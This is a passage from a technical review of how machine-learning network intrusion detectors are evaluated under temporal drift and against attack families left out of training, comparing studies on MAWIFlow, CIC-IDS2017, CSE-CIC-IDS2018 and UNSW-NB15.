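The first version, from 2025, compared samples from January of 2011, 2016 and 2021, which keeps the season constant. A random forest tested on the 2021 sample had an AUROC of 0.90 when trained on 2021 data and 0.61 when trained on 2011 data. The paper also reports 0.55 for a training year printed as 2021, which must be a misprint for 2016. If so, the model trained on five-year-old data did worse than the one trained on ten-year-old data, and age alone does not explain the loss. The AUROC of a neural network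 that combines convolutional and recurrent layers (CNN-BiLSTM) fell only from 0.89 to 0.79 when it was trained on 2011 data.

The version that Schraven and colleagues published in 2026 covers every year from 2007 to 2024 and uses forward chaining. In its simplest form, a researcher trains a detector on 2007 and tests it on each later year, then repeats this with 2008 as the training year, and so on. The lag is the number of years between the latest training year and the test year. The 18 yearly samples give 17 tests at a lag of one year and 13 at a lag of five. This is an advantage over AnoShift because an unusual year such as 2014 affects only one test at each lag.

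MAWIFlow summarises the results with a normalised area under time (nAUT), adapted from the malware research:

nAUT_H = (1/H) × Σ [F(Δ) + F(Δ + 1)] / 2, for Δ from 0 to H − 1

F(Δ) is the median F1 for attacks over all tests with a lag of Δ years, and H is the longest lag included. Suppose F1 is 0.9 at lag 0, and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 at lags of one, two and three years. Then

nAUT₁ = (0.9 + 0.4)/2 = 0.65

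nAUT₃ = (0.65 + 0.35 + 0.25)/3 = 0.42

At lag 0, the model is tested on held-out traffic from the training window, so half of nAUT₁ comes from a test with no drift between years. A steady model with an F1 of 0.65 every year would have an nAUT₁ of 0.65, the same as the model that collapses after a year. Only the longer-horizon nAUT₃ distinguishes them, since the steady model still scores 0.65. The original area under time starts with the first period after training, so it avoids this problem. Over lags 1 to 3, it is 0.30 for the collapsing model and 0.65 for the steady one.

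### Two sets of scores on the same benchmark

In *Evaluating Lightweight Transformers for Network Intrusion Detection under Temporal Drift* (SBSeg 2026), Jardim Neto and Marcondes compared four models on 74 days of MAWIFlow data, about 9.9 million flows. XGBoost, which builds decision trees that each correct the errors of the previous ones, and a plain feed-forward network (MLP) classify one flow at a time. The CNN-BiLSTM and a small transformer take 16 consecutive flows as input and classify the last. For each test, the researchers trained on all years up to a given point, refitted the scaling to those years, and repeated the process with five random seeds.

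The last column of the table is calculated from their figures by subtracting nAUT₁ from five times nAUT₅ and dividing by four. This removes the score at lag 0 and leaves the average for lags of one to five years.

| Model | nAUT₁ | nAUT₃ | nAUT₅ | Lags 1–5 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| CNN-BiLSTM | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| XGBoost | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
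| MLP | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

The transformer scores highest throughout, but the CNN-BiLSTM beats XGBoost only when the same-period score is included. All four models had an F1 of about 0.99 on a random split of CICIoT2023, a dataset of staged attacks on household and other connected devices. This is weak evidence of detection ability, because 97.7% of the flows are attacks and a detector that flagged every flow would also score 0.99.

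The statistical evidence for the ranking is weaker than it looks. The order of the models on nAUT₁ was the same for all five seeds, and a Friedman test, which checks whether several models rank equally, rejected equal ranks (p = 0.002). But no difference between two individual models survived correction for making six comparisons. None could have with five seeds, because the smallest p-value the pairwise test can then produce is 1/32, or 0.031, and the corrected threshold was 0.0083. Reaching that threshold would have taken at least seven seeds. Even then, the result would show only that the ranking is stable when training is repeated on this dataset, not that it holds on another network.

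The experiment also cannot show why the transformer did better. Unlike XGBoost, the transformer takes 16 flows as input at once, but it also differs in architecture and size, and Jardim Neto and Marcondes did not test a version that takes only one flow. Neighbouring flows could well help if attacks on the link come in bursts.

Schraven and colleagues report much higher scores with the same formula, with an nAUT₁ of 0.752 for XGBoost trained on all previous years and 0.732 for the CNN-BiLSTM. The scores are probably higher mainly because their sample has equal numbers of benign and attack flows, and F1 rises with the share of attacks. Flagging every flow in a balanced sample gives an F1 of 0.67, so 0.75 is a modest result. Jardim Neto and Marcondes kept the original mix, in which the attack share ranges from 2.1% in 2017 to 86.3% in 2023. This is closer to the rule about realistic proportions,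 but F1 can then change sharply from year to year even if the detector's error rates stay the same.

The two studies also tuned their models differently. Schraven and colleagues retuned each model for every training window, whereas Jardim Neto and Marcondes tuned once on 2007 traffic and kept those settings up to 2024. Tuning once on early traffic avoids using data from later years, but an operator who retrains every year would probably also retune, so Jardim Neto and Marcondes's scores may somewhat understate what that operator would get. XGBoost is slightly ahead of the CNN-BiLSTM in one study and behind it in the other, so these results are a poor basis for choosing between them.

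### How much history to train on

Forward chaining can use a cumulative window, which keeps all past years, or a rolling window, which keeps only the most recent ones. Schraven and colleagues found that rolling windows of two or three years gave the best balance between initial accuracy and later robustness. Jardim Neto and Marcondes made the cumulative window their main test because it resembles how an operator would retrain on all available data. They also ran rolling windows of one, two and three years, and the ranking of the models changed with the window, so the transformer's lead applies only to cumulative training.

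Training on old traffic can reduce a detector's performance because strict concept drift makes some of the old labels wrong. In the 2025 version of MAWIFlow, Schraven and colleagues trained the CNN-BiLSTM on combinations of years and tested it on 2021. Adding 2016 data to the 2011 training data slightly lowered its AUROC, although 2016 is closer to the test year. Training on all three years together also reduced performance.

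More training data can also worsen detection over much shorter periods. Michel, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis*, trained XGBoost on the first two days or the first five days of UGR16, which contains about a month of traffic from an internet provider in the summer of 2016. With ordinary flow features, the two models performed almost the same on the following weeks. With added features that describe which machines communicate with each other, the five-day model's Matthews correlation coefficient was on average 0.22 lower than the two-day model's.

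A short window does not guarantee good performance either. In the second half of the third week, the model trained on the first two days with ordinary features fell to a coefficient of 0.03, close to guessing. Models retrained on the preceding half-week also degraded severely then. The extended version of the malware study, *TESSERACT* (2024), likewise warns that retrained classifiers may not stay consistent over time. The best window probably depends on how often a network's traffic changes abruptly, so the two or three years found best on one backbone link are at most a starting point for tuning.

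### Whether the labels stayed the same

All these scores compare a detector's output with labels, and nobody checked the labels by hand across the full period of either dataset. If the labels become less accurate, or their meaning changes, the score falls even if the detector works as well as before. Suppose a perfect detector flags all 100 attacks in a later year, but the labelling method recognises only 50 of them. The other 50 count as false alarms, and F1 is 0.67 instead of 1.

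MAWILab's labels may not be consistent across years, because the four anomaly detectors behind them date from 2010 or earlier and may flag different things as the traffic changes. Schraven and colleagues counted the label filters per day and found fewer in recent years. The maintainers stopped collecting data in December 2024 because the quality of the recordings was falling.

The attack class is also very broad. MAWILab sorts groups of alarms into "anomalous", "suspicious" and "notice", and the last two contain groups that its combining step rejected. The 2025 version of MAWIFlow counts all three as attacks. Its reported accuracy, precision and recall imply that 56% to 74% of the flows in each sample were labelled as attacks. A model that recognised real attacks but ignored the rejected alarms would score badly on this test.

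A random forest trained and tested within 2021 did about as well as one trained and tested within 2011. A model can therefore learn the 2021 labels from the features, which rules out random labels as the explanation for the drop from 0.90 to 0.61. But the labels may not mean the same thing in both years. If the four detectors flagged one kind of traffic in 2011 and another in 2021, both sets of labels would be easy to learn, and a model trained on the 2011 labels would still fail on the 2021 labels. This could account for part of the drop.

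The Kyoto labels have different weaknesses. Nearly all of the roughly 645 million attack sessions are labeled as attacks because of the machine they reached, and only 3.6% of them triggered an alert from the intrusion detection system. Tada and colleagues examined the busiest Japanese sources and found that about 70 million sessions from Kyoto University's own addresses, about 11% of the attack class, were not malicious. They say that most of the Japanese "attacks" came from badly configured network equipment. If the 70 million sessions are concentrated in certain years, a detector's score will change between years according to how it classifies traffic from such equipment.

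The intrusion detection system changed from a Symantec product to a Sourcefire one in 2010, and its alerts are missing for nine months in 2009 and 2010. This matters less for AnoShift, because so few of its attack labels depend on those alerts, than for anyone who uses the alerts to study particular types of attack over time.

A single event can also distort a year's score. On 27 March 2015, one address sent 17.6 million sessions to the honeypots in about three hours. At the usual rate of around 10 million attack sessions a month, that is roughly an eighth of the year's attacks. On a random sample of those attacks, how a detector scores this one sender's sessions could change its AUROC for 2015 by more than 0.1. The sessions are probably labeled correctly, but because so many come from one sender, the yearly score is a less reliable measure of performance on attacks in general than one would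 expect from the number of sessions.

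## What a time split of a short staged capture measures

Most published scores come from staged datasets that cover five to ten days, in which the experimenters usually ran each attack in only one or two sessions. Splitting such a dataset by time separates older from newer traffic, but it also determines which attacks the model can train on.

### One cut through a five-day calendar

The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's timetable for CIC-IDS2017 shows the problem. Suppose a researcher trains on Monday to Thursday and tests on Friday.

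| Day | Attacks | Part of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | None | Training |
| Tuesday | Password guessing against file-transfer (FTP) and remote-login (SSH) services | Training |
| Wednesday | Slowloris, SlowHTTPTest, Hulk, GoldenEye, Heartbleed | Training |
| Thursday | Three web attacks; infiltration, followed by scanning from the infected machine | Training |
| Friday | Botnet, port scan, distributed denial of service (DDoS) | Test |

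None of Friday's three attack labels appears in the training part. They cover about 289,000 flows, by the counts in *A Review of Various Datasets for Machine Learning Algorithm-Based Intrusion Detection System* (2025). The test part contains none of the labelled attacks from Tuesday to Thursday, so it cannot show whether detection of those attacks got worse over time.

Moczkodan and Ragab (2026), in *Do Transformers Actually Help Intrusion Detection?*, split the same dataset after the first 80% of flows. They grouped flows into conversations and used 13 classes, only two of which appeared in the test part. All nine models had a macro-F1 between 0.48 and 0.52, about what a model gets by labelling everything benign. They called the split degenerate and attributed the result to the attack schedule.

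### Three splits of the same ten days

*The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* compares three ways of splitting CSE-CIC-IDS2018, which has ten days of traffic. After cleaning, the data contained 875,951 flows in 15 classes, one benign and 14 attack classes. The experiment used a random forest, LightGBM (boosted decision trees, similar to XGBoost) and a feed-forward network (MLP), each with the same settings throughout. Every split put 60% of the flows in the training part:

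- The random split divided each class by chance.
- The stratified time split trained on the earliest 60% of each class and tested on the rest.
- The class-blind time split made a single cut after the earliest 60% of all flows.

| Model | Random, macro-F1 | Stratified time, macro-F1 | Class-blind time, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.807 | 0.787 | 0.021 |
| LightGBM | 0.824 | 0.811 | 0.025 |
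| MLP | 0.786 | 0.796 | 0.021 |

The class-blind split left seven attack classes out of training, and the random forest classified none of their flows correctly. It flagged only about one benign flow in 900 (a false-positive rate of 0.0011).

The random forest's random and class-blind scores differed by 0.782 (95% interval 0.746 to 0.801). The interval comes from resampling individual test flows, so it does not account for similarity between flows from the same attack session or for any variation from retraining the model with another random seed.

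As a control, the researcher trained a model on shuffled labels under the random split. Its macro-F1 was 0.065, close to the paper's stated chance level of 1/15. The researcher concluded that the pipeline leaks no information from the test part. This control can detect test labels being passed to the model, but it cannot detect near-copies of test flows in the training part, because shuffling gives those copies random labels too.

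The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's timetable for this dataset helps locate the cut. Password guessing and four denial-of-service tools ran from 14 to 16 February 2018. The flooding tools LOIC and HOIC followed on 20 and 21 February respectively, and the web attacks, infiltration and botnet came later. A cut between 20 and 21 February would leave exactly seven classes unseen if a 19-minute run of LOIC over UDP on 20 February left no labelled flows in the training part.

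The paper names SSH password guessing among the classes after the cut, but it is on the first afternoon in the timetable. Either the example is a mistake or some flows were out of order. An ordering error would change which classes were missing, but the detector would still score zero on any missing class.

The cut comes after 60% of the flows rather than 60% of the recording time, so its date also depends on how many flows of each class the researcher keeps. Benign flows make up 18% of this sample, compared with roughly 84% of the original dataset. A different sample could put other classes in the test part.

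### Whether the missing classes caused the collapse

The paper's explanation rests on two premises:

1. The stratified time split tests on later traffic, and scores barely fall. Time alone therefore does little harm.
2. The class-blind split uses the same data and models but removes some classes from training.

It concludes that the missing classes, and not gradual drift, caused the collapse.

The first premise is true only over very short periods. The Hulk attack, for example, ran once, from 13:45 to 14:19. If it sent flows at a steady rate, the stratified split put the first 20 minutes in the training set and the last 14 in the test set, with the same tool, attacker and victim in both. Several other attacks ran only once, for between 41 and 97 minutes. The web attacks and infiltration each ran on two days, so the split may separate those days. Benign traffic covers the whole recording,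 but its first and last days are only 16 days apart.

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) reports a similar result on CIC-IDS2017, with detection rates of 96.2% to 99.8% for known attacks under a time split within each family. These scores show that the later part of a session resembles the earlier part, but not how a detector would handle the same attack next month.

The second premise leaves out that the class-blind split also trains on benign traffic from the early days and tests on benign traffic from the later ones. This change is unlikely to have caused the collapse, since the random forest still recognised nearly all the later benign flows.

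The conclusion is therefore right for this dataset, but it follows largely from how macro-F1 is calculated. A classifier can only assign labels from its training data, so its F1 on a class missing from that data is zero. If the test part contains only benign traffic and seven unseen classes, only the benign class can score above zero. Even a detector that flagged every attack flow and no benign flow would have a macro-F1 of at most 1/8, or 0.125. If the average covers all 15 classes, the maximum is 0.067.

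This also explains why Moczkodan and Ragab's models scored around 0.50 after a similar failure. A model that recognises the benign flows and misses the only attack class gets an average of about (1 + 0)/2. In the CSE-CIC-IDS2018 experiment, the average includes many more zeros, and benign F1 is also low because benign flows are a small minority of the test data and the model labels most attacks benign. The difference between 0.50 and 0.02 is therefore weak evidence about which detector is better.

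The paper also advises practitioners to expect their largest failures from new attack types "rather than from slow distributional drift in known ones". Ten days of traffic cannot support this comparison. On Kyoto 2006+, several anomaly detectors performed well for up to three years after training and then fell below chance. A ten-day test would have missed this decline.

### A wrong name can still be an alarm

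A class the model has never trained on always has an F1 of zero, but its flows can still trigger alarms. Suppose a test contains 100 benign flows and 100 flows from HOIC, an attack missing from the training data. The model labels all the benign flows correctly, but it labels 90 of the HOIC flows "Hulk" and the other ten benign. The operator gets an alarm for 90% of the attack flows, though each alarm names the wrong attack. F1 is 0.95 for benign and 0 for HOIC, so macro-F1, their average, is 0.48.

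Some software also includes in the average any label that the model predicted, even if the test contains no such flows. Hulk then adds another zero to the average, and macro-F1 drops to 0.32. A model that labels everything benign never uses the Hulk label and gets 0.33, slightly more than the detector that catches 90% of the attack.

Experiments also show that detecting an attack can be easier than identifying its type. Campos (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, trained models on all but one attack campaign and tested them on the campaign left out. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a shallow random forest trained only to separate attacks from benign traffic detected 69% of attack flows. The multi-class version, trained to identify the type of attack, had a recall of 22%. The two figures are not fully comparable because Campos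 excluded attacks with a single campaign from some multi-class tests.

*The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* does not report the share of attack flows that received any attack label, but its other scores allow a rough estimate. Besides macro-F1, it gives an F1 weighted by class size (0.051 for the random forest) and a Matthews correlation coefficient (0.026). If benign is the only class with an F1 above zero, these scores are most consistent with benign flows making up about 17% of the test part and the model labeling about 96% of all test flows benign. In that case, roughly one attack flow in twenty raised an alarm. The random forest did miss most of the new attacks, but a macro-F1 of 0.02 alone could not have shown this.

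### Monday to Thursday against Friday

A binary detector avoids the naming problem because it only has to call a flow an attack. Bouke, Sayeed and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection*, trained such detectors on 150,000 flows from Monday to Thursday of CIC-IDS2017 and tested them on 100,000 flows from Friday. They were studying features based on entropy, which measures how varied a flow's packets are. LightGBM, with both ordinary and entropy features, gave these results:

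| Friday's attack | Test flows | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| DDoS | 18,888 | 18.2% |
| Port scan | 18,480 | 0.1% |
| Botnet | 329 | 0% |

The false-positive rate was 0.03%. With random five-fold cross-validation on the same dataset, LightGBM detected 99.8% of attack flows at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The drop on Friday is therefore due to missed attacks, not an effect of macro-F1.

However, its size depends on the model. A random forest with the same features detected 28% of Friday's attack flows, compared with about 8% for LightGBM. Adding the entropy features made almost no difference to either. LightGBM still had an AUROC of 0.86 on Friday's traffic, but it scored most attack flows too low to trigger an alarm.

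Bouke and colleagues also replayed all 703,000 Friday flows in order, divided into 20 equal windows. LightGBM detected at most 0.5% of attack flows in windows 3 to 8, and 10% to 25% in windows 9 to 14. The paper attributes the first period to DDoS and the second to port scans, but the two names are probably swapped. The attribution contradicts the paper's own detection rates for the two attacks, and the timetable lists the scans first, from 13:55 to 15:29, and the DDoS attack from 15:56.

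Bouke and colleagues attribute the missed scans to the difference between Friday's attacks and those of the earlier days, but Thursday's infiltration also included scanning. The dataset labels only 36 flows from that afternoon as infiltration, far fewer than one would expect from scans of the internal network. Campos also used a corrected version of the dataset, which labels about 72,000 more flows as port scans or infiltration than the original does. Many of these are probably Thursday's scans, which are labeled benign in the original. If so, the detector was trained on scans labeled benign, and its 0.1% detection rate partly reflects wrong labels rather than the novelty of Friday's attack.

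Bouke and colleagues also tested botnet detection without splitting the data by time. They trained on every attack family except botnet and infiltration, then tested on those two. The training data included port scans and DDoS, which the dataset labels only on Friday, so the models had seen attack traffic from the same day as the botnet. Neither LightGBM nor the random forest detected a single botnet or infiltration flow with any of the three feature sets. The botnet's absence from training is therefore enough to explain why the models detected no botnet flows in the Friday test, even without drift.

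This held-out test contains only 157 botnet flows and two infiltration flows. Missing both infiltration flows is almost no evidence of how well a detector finds infiltration, since one that catches half of such flows would miss both a quarter of the time. The botnet flows all come from one morning, so they are weaker evidence than 157 separate attacks would be.

The weighted F1 was nevertheless above 0.998 for the models that used ordinary features, because benign flows made up 99.9% of the test. The low false-positive rates also need some caution, because some of these benign flows may have been in the training data. The test has 182,177 of them, exactly as many as the paper's cross-validation used in total.

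### The question each split answers

On a short staged capture, a random split tests whether a detector can recognise other flows from the sessions it trained on, while a stratified time split tests it on the later part of those sessions, often only minutes afterwards. For benign traffic and the few attacks that ran on several days, the time split also tests whether the detector can recognise traffic from a few days later.

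If the researcher reports the share of attack flows that received any attack label, a class-blind time split mainly measures whether the detector raises an alarm for attacks it has never seen. The result is better evidence about novelty than about drift. It is still a crude test of novelty, because the attack schedule determines which classes are missing from training, and several are usually missing at once. Leaving out one chosen attack family at a time gives a clearer answer and lets the researcher use benign traffic from the same days for training and testing.

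## Attack families left out of training

A leave-one-family-out test removes one attack family from training and leaves the network and the benign traffic unchanged, so any drop in detection comes from the missing family.

### The procedure

Abdulhamid Zaro ran this test for *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, published in November 2026, on a version of CIC-IDS2017 in which other researchers had corrected many errors. The procedure was as follows:

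1. Group the attack labels into families. Zaro used six: denial of service (DoS), distributed denial of service (DDoS), port scans, password guessing, botnet and web attacks.
2. Divide the flows of each family, and the benign flows, at random into a training pool (70%) and a test pool (30%).
3. Remove one family from the training pool and train a new detector on benign traffic and the other five families.
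4. Score a separate set of benign validation flows and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of their scores, so that about 1% of benign traffic raises an alarm.
5. Run the detector on test flows from the removed family and record the share that it flags.
6. Repeat for every family, and repeat the whole process with new random seeds.

Skipping step 4 makes results for different families hard to compare, because each retrained detector scores flows on its own scale. The same threshold could give one detector a false-positive rate of 0.1% and another 3%. The validation flows have to be benign, since an operator has no labelled flows from a new attack.

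With four detectors, six families and five seeds, the test takes 120 training runs, but all the main experiments together took only 76 minutes on one rented graphics processor.

### Four detectors on corrected CIC-IDS2017

Zaro tested a random forest, XGBoost, a small convolutional network (1D-CNN) and the FT-Transformer, a transformer for tabular data. Each model classified traffic only as attack or benign. When all six attack families were in the training data, the models detected 99.9% to 100% of attack flows at a false-positive rate of about 1%. The next table shows the percentage of each family's flows they detected when that family was left out of training, averaged over five seeds.

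| Removed family | Test flows | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoS | 5,000 | 98.8 | 97.9 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| DDoS | 5,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Port scan | 2,309 | 48.1 | 9.7 | 5.8 | 6.9 |
| Password guessing | 2,080 | 57.3 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 2.3 |
| Botnet | 221 | 94.0 | 20.6 | 28.5 | 17.6 |
| Web attacks | 32 | 58.8 | 8.7 | 16.3 | 6.2 |
| Mean of the six | | 76.2 | 40.2 | 25.8 | 22.8 |

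DDoS is the only family that all four detectors caught, probably because it resembles the DoS traffic that was still in the training data. But when DoS was removed and DDoS was kept, the two neural networks caught only about 4% of DoS flows. The DoS family includes several tools, some fast and some slow, whereas the DDoS flows come from a single afternoon, so training on DDoS alone may cover only part of the range of DoS traffic.

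Some of these averages do not match the result of any single run. The random forest caught 81% to 85% of port scans with two of the seeds and 23% to 26% with the other three. The FT-Transformer caught 88% of botnet flows with one seed and none with the other four. A researcher who ran either test once could have reported either a high or a low detection rate. Changing the seed changes both the sampled flows and the model's starting state, and the study does not separate the two effects.

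The averages stayed low when Zaro used a stratified time split and when Zaro used a corrected release of CSE-CIC-IDS2018 with three seeds. Neither repeat included the FT-Transformer.

| Mean detection of removed families, % | CIC-IDS2017, random split | CIC-IDS2017, time split | CSE-CIC-IDS2018, random split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 76.2 | 69.6 | 83.3 |
| XGBoost | 40.2 | 37.2 | 71.0 |
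| 1D-CNN | 25.8 | 18.2 | 28.5 |

In the time split, the detectors missed more attacks, and their false-positive rate on later benign traffic rose to between 1.4% and 1.6%.

The results for each attack family varied a lot between the two datasets. XGBoost caught 4% of unseen password guessing in the 2017 data and all of it in the 2018 data. The 1D-CNN caught every unseen DDoS flow in the 2017 data but only 41% in the 2018 data. Port scans and web attacks were hard for all three models to detect in both datasets. Results from one dataset are therefore not enough to show whether detectors can recognise an unseen attack family, such as botnets.

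Results also depend on the version of the dataset. When Bouke and colleagues left botnet traffic out of training on the original CIC-IDS2017, their random forest detected none of it, whereas Zaro's, which used the corrected release, detected 94%. A stricter threshold cannot fully explain the gap, because the random forest from Bouke and colleagues ranked the omitted attacks below chance, with an AUROC of 0.431. The corrected release has 736 botnet flows, compared with 1,956 in the original, so the two studies tested partly different traffic.

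### A good ranking with few alarms

When port scans were left out of training, XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.949 on them but detected only 10% at a 1% false-positive rate. The AUROC means that a randomly chosen port scan scored higher than a randomly chosen benign flow about 95% of the time, but a port scan had to score higher than 99% of benign flows to raise an alarm.

Suppose there are 100,000 benign flows and every scan scores higher than exactly 95,000 of them. The AUROC is then 0.95. But the other 5,000 benign flows score higher than every scan, and the threshold allows only 1,000 false alarms, so the detector catches no scans. To catch them, the operator would have to accept 5,000 false alarms.

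Models with similar AUROCs can also differ greatly in how many attacks they detect. Averaged over the six removed families, AUROC was 0.963 for the random forest and 0.966 for XGBoost, although the random forest detected almost twice as many attacks. Bouke and colleagues report a more extreme case, in which LightGBM had an AUROC of 0.755 on the removed families but detected none of their flows. Zaro recommends reporting AUROC, detection at a fixed false-positive rate, and the result for each seed.

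### Detectors meant for unknown attacks

Every attack family is new to an anomaly detector. Zaro tested an Isolation Forest and an autoencoder at the same 1% false-positive rate. Averaged across the six families, they detected 10.5% and 4.6% of attacks, respectively, less than any of the supervised detectors. Their AUROCs, 0.88 and 0.90, again look much better than the detection rates. Benign traffic includes many odd flows, and an attack has to look stranger than 99% of all benign flows to be detected. The Isolation Forest did better on port scans, catching 61%, more than any supervised detector that had not trained on them.

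*Unsupervised Anomaly Detectors to Detect Intrusions in the Current Threat Landscape* (2020) reports more optimistic results. It compares 17 algorithms on 11 datasets, and the best algorithm had a Matthews correlation coefficient above 0.8 on six of them. But an operator facing an unknown attack cannot know in advance which algorithm will do best, and the coefficient is not measured at a fixed false-positive rate. The two studies are compatible because an anomaly detector with a well-chosen algorithm can do well on a favourable dataset and still miss most attacks at a 1% false-positive rate.

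Open-set methods try to recognise inputs that belong to none of the training classes. Zaro trained a random forest and XGBoost to name the attack family, and flagged a flow if the model predicted an attack class or predicted "benign" with low confidence. Mean detection of families left out of training fell from 76.2% to 67.0% for the random forest and rose from 40.2% to 52.7% for XGBoost. Nearly all of XGBoost's gain came from the botnet family, where detection rose from 21% to 90%. That gain is weak evidence that the method helps, because botnet has only 221 test flows and its detection rate varied widely between seeds in the main experiment.

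Much higher scores for "zero-day" detection sometimes come from a different definition of novelty. *A Cross-Dataset based Zero-Day Intrusion Detection System* (2026) reports 99.07% accuracy on novel attacks, but it labels a flow zero-day if its distance score reaches a threshold set at the 80th percentile. That accuracy therefore measures how well the system reproduces a distance rule. A leave-one-family-out test takes its labels from the record of which attacks ran, so it can reveal attacks that a distance rule would miss.

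### Small changes to known attacks

Some researchers simulate new attacks by altering the features of known ones. Zaro was originally going to use this method too, and included attack families left out of training only to check whether the altered flows behaved like genuinely new attacks. They did not, so the study examined that mismatch instead.

The alterations affected only features an attacker can influence, such as the size and timing of the packets it sends. In the main comparison, they at most roughly doubled the value of a typical feature. Zaro used several automated searches for changes that would lower a detector's score and took the lowest detection rate any search produced.

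| Model | Known attacks after the most effective changes, % detected | Removed families, % detected |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.7 | 76.2 |
| XGBoost | 99.7 | 40.2 |
| 1D-CNN | 90.9 | 25.8 |
| FT-Transformer | 94.6 | 22.8 |

The gap was between 24 and 72 percentage points, and it was positive for every model and seed. An altered flow stays close to the original attack in feature space, while a new family can lie in a completely different region. Blending flows from two known families produced a similar mismatch, with detection between 71% and 95%.

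The first column could be too high for two reasons. The searches might have missed more effective alterations, but for the two tree-based models an exact solver confirmed that at least 99.8% of the sampled flows would stay detected under any permitted change. The altered flows might also have been unrealistic, and most were, because their features contradicted one another, as when the byte rate differed from bytes divided by duration. Zaro recalculated the dependent features and repeated the experiment, and the gap was still 24 to 70 points.

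Resistance to small changes may overstate how many new attacks models catch, and there is only thin evidence that it helps to choose between them. Its rank correlation with the detection of unseen attacks was 0.60 (p = 0.21), but a test on four models was unlikely to be conclusive. The random forest and XGBoost were equally resistant, yet one caught nearly twice as many unseen attacks as the other.

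### Why some families are easier to detect than others

Sarhan, Layeghy and colleagues (2021) reached a more favourable conclusion with a similar test in *From Zero-Shot Machine Learning to Zero-Day Attack Detection*. They used UNSW-NB15, a staged dataset from 2015 with nine attack families, and left each family out of training in turn, which they called zero-shot learning. The test set contained all the families, but their main score, the zero-day detection rate, counts only flows from the one left out. It averaged 85.5% across the nine families for a feed-forward network (MLP) and 80.7% for a random forest.

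They explain the differences between families by the distance between the training set without the family and the test set with it. They computed the Wasserstein distance, a form of optimal transport, for each feature and averaged the results. The table lists five of the nine families, with flow counts from Campos.

| Removed family | Flows in dataset | Approximate distance | MLP, % detected | Random forest, % detected |
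|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 215,481 | 1.0 | 95.9 | 59.1 |
| Exploits | 44,525 | 0.5 | 90.3 | 94.4 |
| Fuzzers | 24,246 | 0.5 | 20.1 | 14.8 |
| DoS | 16,353 | 0.2 | 92.8 | 96.9 |
| Backdoor | 2,329 | 0.2 | 99.0 | 99.6 |

Fuzzers, which send malformed or random input to find faults in a program, fit the explanation. Generic has the largest distance, but the MLP still caught 96% of it. Exploits has the same distance as Fuzzers, and both models caught at least 90% of it.

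This distance also depends on the size of the family. If the training and test sets are otherwise alike, adding a family that makes up a share p of the test set gives

W(train, test) = p × W(family, everything else)

The three families with the largest distances are also the three largest in the dataset. Generic has more than 1,200 times as many flows as Worms, the smallest family, with 174 flows. Worms would therefore have to be more than 1,200 times as far from the rest of the traffic to get the same score. Comparing the removed family directly with the other attacks would avoid this problem.

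Alalawi (2026), in *When Calibrated Detectors Meet New Attacks*, made such a comparison on the same dataset. XGBoost's detection rate on Fuzzers fell from 90% to 40% when they were left out of training. For each of the six other families tested, the rate stayed at 98% or above. Alalawi then trained classifiers to separate each family from the other attacks, and from benign traffic. Shellcode and Worms were slightly easier to tell from other attacks than Fuzzers were (AUROC 0.99 against 0.98), but the detector still caught Shellcode and Worms. Fuzzers were harder to tell from benign traffic (AUROC 0.942) than the other families were (at least 0.997).

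This is a more convincing explanation for UNSW-NB15, because a detector that only separates attacks from benign traffic can flag an attack unlike any other, as long as it also looks unlike benign traffic. But the explanation is based on one family on which detection failed, and it does not explain Zaro's results. XGBoost detected 99.99% of attacks there when all families were in training, so port scans and password guessing must have been easy to separate from benign traffic. It still missed over 90% of each when they were left out of training. A detector learns only the boundaries it needs for its training data, so a new family can fall on the benign side even if a different boundary would have separated it easily.

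The operating point may account for part of the Fuzzers result, because Sarhan and colleagues did not fix the false-positive rate. The random forest's rate was 0.06% with Fuzzers left out of training, but between 0.33% and 0.38% with any other family left out. The model would probably have detected more Fuzzers attacks if its threshold had been reset to give the same false-positive rate in every test.

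The choice of features also matters. Sarhan and colleagues repeated the test on a version of the dataset with features from NetFlow, a format that many routers export, and the MLP caught 76% of unseen Fuzzers instead of 20%. They attribute the improvement to the features, but the two versions also divide the traffic differently, with 321,283 attack flows in one and 95,053 in the other. Spanos and Kantzavelou (2026), in *Evaluating ML-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, also studied how the number of dimensions in the data affects detection of unseen attacks. They describe the near-perfect scores in the field as an "illusion of model efficacy" that fades when classifiers face such attacks, and propose seven criteria for evaluating detectors.

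### How new a removed family is

Dataset builders decide where one attack family ends and another begins, and a family left out of training may closely resemble one that remains. In UNSW-NB15, Campos found that a model trained to classify attacks by family often labelled DoS and Shellcode flows as Exploits. Removing DoS from such a dataset leaves similar traffic in training under another label, which probably contributes to the high scores reported by Sarhan and colleagues.

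In *A False Sense of Security?*, Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022) tested three detectors on packets from a gas pipeline's control system, with seven categories of attack. Leaving one category out of training reduced a random forest's detection of it from 97.8% to 2.2%, but the forest still caught all of another category that it had never seen. To check whether categories overlapped, they then trained detectors on one category at a time and tested them on all the others. If a detector trained only on category A catches category B, the two overlap for that detector, and leaving out B alone is a weak test of whether it can detect new attacks. They found such overlap only in special cases.

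The pairing of DoS and DDoS has a large effect on Zaro's averages. The last column below averages the per-family results without these two families, although both remain in training for the other tests.

| Mean detection, % | All six families | Four largest | Weighted by flows | Without DoS and DDoS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 76 | 76 | 85 | 65 |
| XGBoost | 40 | 53 | 70 | 11 |
| 1D-CNN | 26 | 28 | 37 | 13 |
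| FT-Transformer | 23 | 28 | 37 | 8 |

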